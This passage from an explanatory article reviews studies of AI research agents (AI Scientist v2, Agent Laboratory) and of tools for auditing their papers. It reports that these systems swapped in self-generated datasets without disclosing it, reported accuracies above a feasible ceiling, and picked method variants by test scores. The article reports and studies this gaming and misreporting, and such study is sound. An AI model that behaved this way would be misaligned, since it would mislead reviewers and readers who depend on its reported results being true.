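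One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% and defined it as the share of trials in which an agent reached its goal. But the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. A renderer would still have printed 85.5 ± 4.5% correctly, with a link to the run.

The 14% share for result fabrications could be too low or too high. A mistyped number from a faulty experiment counts only as an experiment fabrication, which lowers the share. But Claude Code's most common labelling error was to call an experiment fabrication a result fabrication, which raises it.

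AI reviewers at the conference criticised only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims (13.8%). They did worst on experiment fabrications, at 10.2%. Most reviews that caught a fabrication had noticed a contradiction inside the paper, and only 2 of 49 had compared the text with code.

### A task with known limits

Luo and colleagues tested AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that carries out research ideas with as much human help as the user wants. They invented a task so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels it "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The research system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

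Luo and colleagues control the rule, the labels and the difficulty, so they can design each test so that a particular fault has a visible effect.

**Poor benchmark choice.** The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed in random order under random five-letter names. The prompt gave the best previous score for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82.4% of 945 runs it took the first four on the list, and removing the scores hardly changed this. AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty groups. Without the scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. The result for AI Scientist v2 covers only the roughly one-third of its research plans that named any of the datasets.

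To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so its accuracy can't go much above 80% or 70%. A much higher score means the program has seen the test labels or wasn't tested on the original data.

In 20 runs of each system, Luo and colleagues found no use of test data in training, but both systems sometimes replaced the supplied dataset. Agent Laboratory used a subset of the data in one run and generated its own in another, and neither paper disclosed this. AI Scientist v2 used subsets or new data in five runs, and its papers didn't always mention the change. The reported accuracy was 100% in three of these runs and 97.48% in another, far above the ceiling. A random sample of the supplied test set would still contain flipped labels unless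 it was tiny, so these four scores probably came from newly generated data.

A news summary by Library Learning Space (2026) describes the systems' behaviour as "making up data". In these runs, the systems generated a dataset and measured accuracy on it, so the scores were real outputs, but the systems wrongly presented them as results on the supplied benchmark.

The ceiling can't rule out all leakage. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 55% on a task where guessing gives 50%. If leaked labels had raised such a score to 65%, it would still have looked normal.

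**Metric misuse.** The third test offered two equally valid metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes:

SWA = Σ C(S) · 1[prediction correct] / Σ C(S)

Here C(S) is the number of different shapes in sequence S, from 1 to 4, and both sums run over all test sequences. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with colours. Luo and colleagues then mislabelled 30% of the sequences with either four shapes or four colours. With noise in the colours, a simple baseline program scored 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA, so a system that selected the more favourable metric would report only SWA.

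The order of the metrics in the prompt influenced which ones were reported more than the scores did. Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, even when it was the less favourable metric. When CWA came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, under colour noise, it reported only SWA, which was the higher score, but three runs are too few to show that this was the reason. AI Scientist v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of 40 runs it replaced both with others, such as the F1 score.

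### Choosing a run by its test score

The fourth test found the clearest fault. Both systems let a language model see test scores when it chooses between versions of a method, instead of limiting it to validation data.

Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects with each system and took five versions from each project. In the control condition, the version with the best training and validation results also had the best test result, and so on down to the worst. In the manipulated condition, they reversed only the test scores. A selector that ignores test scores would choose the same versions in both conditions. Each condition had 200 trials per system:

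| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, control | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The effect is too large to be chance. In nearly half the trials, AI Scientist v2 chose the version that was worst on everything except the test set. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates results in ordinary papers, where validation and test results usually agree better than in the reversed condition. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which includes a similar task with noisy labels, counts it as fabrication to select a model using test labels without disclosing it.

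A perfect renderer would not help. Suppose the team in the running example tries five variants of the new method, and each has one run in the tracker:

| Variant | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.824 | 0.806 |
| B | 0.819 | 0.811 |
| C | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| D | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| E | 0.806 | 0.798 |

The five variants have a mean test accuracy of 0.812, the same as the baseline's mean. A selector that uses validation accuracy picks A, and the paper reports 0.806, slightly below the baseline. One that uses the test scores picks C. The renderer then reads C's result from the tracker and prints a sentence in which both numbers are real and traceable: "The new method reaches an accuracy of 0.830, compared with 0.812 for the baseline."

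FabScore could well label the 0.830 "verified", because rerunning variant C gives the same accuracy. Only the record of the other four runs shows that the gain came from the selection. A pipeline can prevent this by withholding all test scores until it has chosen a variant.

### An auditor with and without the trace

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the four faults in a finished project. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw either the paper alone or the paper with its code and *trace logs*, the step-by-step record of the system's work. These are the results in the study's latest revision:

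| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects found, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

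With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. This is strong evidence that reviewers need the trace to detect these faults, though the size of the improvement from adding it depends partly on how Luo and colleagues built the test. They inserted faults that were rare or absent in the original projects. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper, and if they left it unchanged, an auditor who saw only the paper had no evidence of the leakage.

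Luo and colleagues also attribute separate benefits to the logs and the code, but they published results only for the paper by itself and for all the material together.

The instructions for detecting selection by test score describe that fault but mistakenly end by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received this wording, it may partly explain why accuracy was lowest for that fault.

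Checking the paper alone can still help find other faults. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a tool that looks for invented tables by measuring how well the numbers fit the surrounding table text. It can flag suspicious papers for closer review, but it can't use code or logs, so it can't detect a real score that someone selected unfairly.

### Missed faults, false alarms and cost

FabScore extracts results only from tables, figures and the results section. It would miss a stale 0.818 in the abstract and a claim of "significantly better" without a number. The trace auditor receives detection rules for four named faults, so it may miss others. It also depends on complete logs. If a team leaves four of its five variants out of the logs, the trace won't show the selection, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss misuse that the logs don't reflect.

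False alarms are a serious problem for the trace auditor. If its four checks err independently at the measured rates, only 23% of sound papers (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73) would pass all of them, and a person would have to clear the rest. A newer model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a conference shouldn't reject papers on an auditor's verdict alone.

Rendering takes much less work, because one export script serves every later version of the paper. FabScore has to be run again for every paper, and the papers in its study contained 48 claims on average. Each claim that needs execution gets its own agent session and possibly a new training run. Chen and colleagues don't report the cost per paper. The code for *FabScore* lets a user stop after static analysis, so a conference could analyze the code of every submission and rerun only the doubtful ones. The trace audit needs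 no reruns, but someone has to collect the full logs and examine the alarms.
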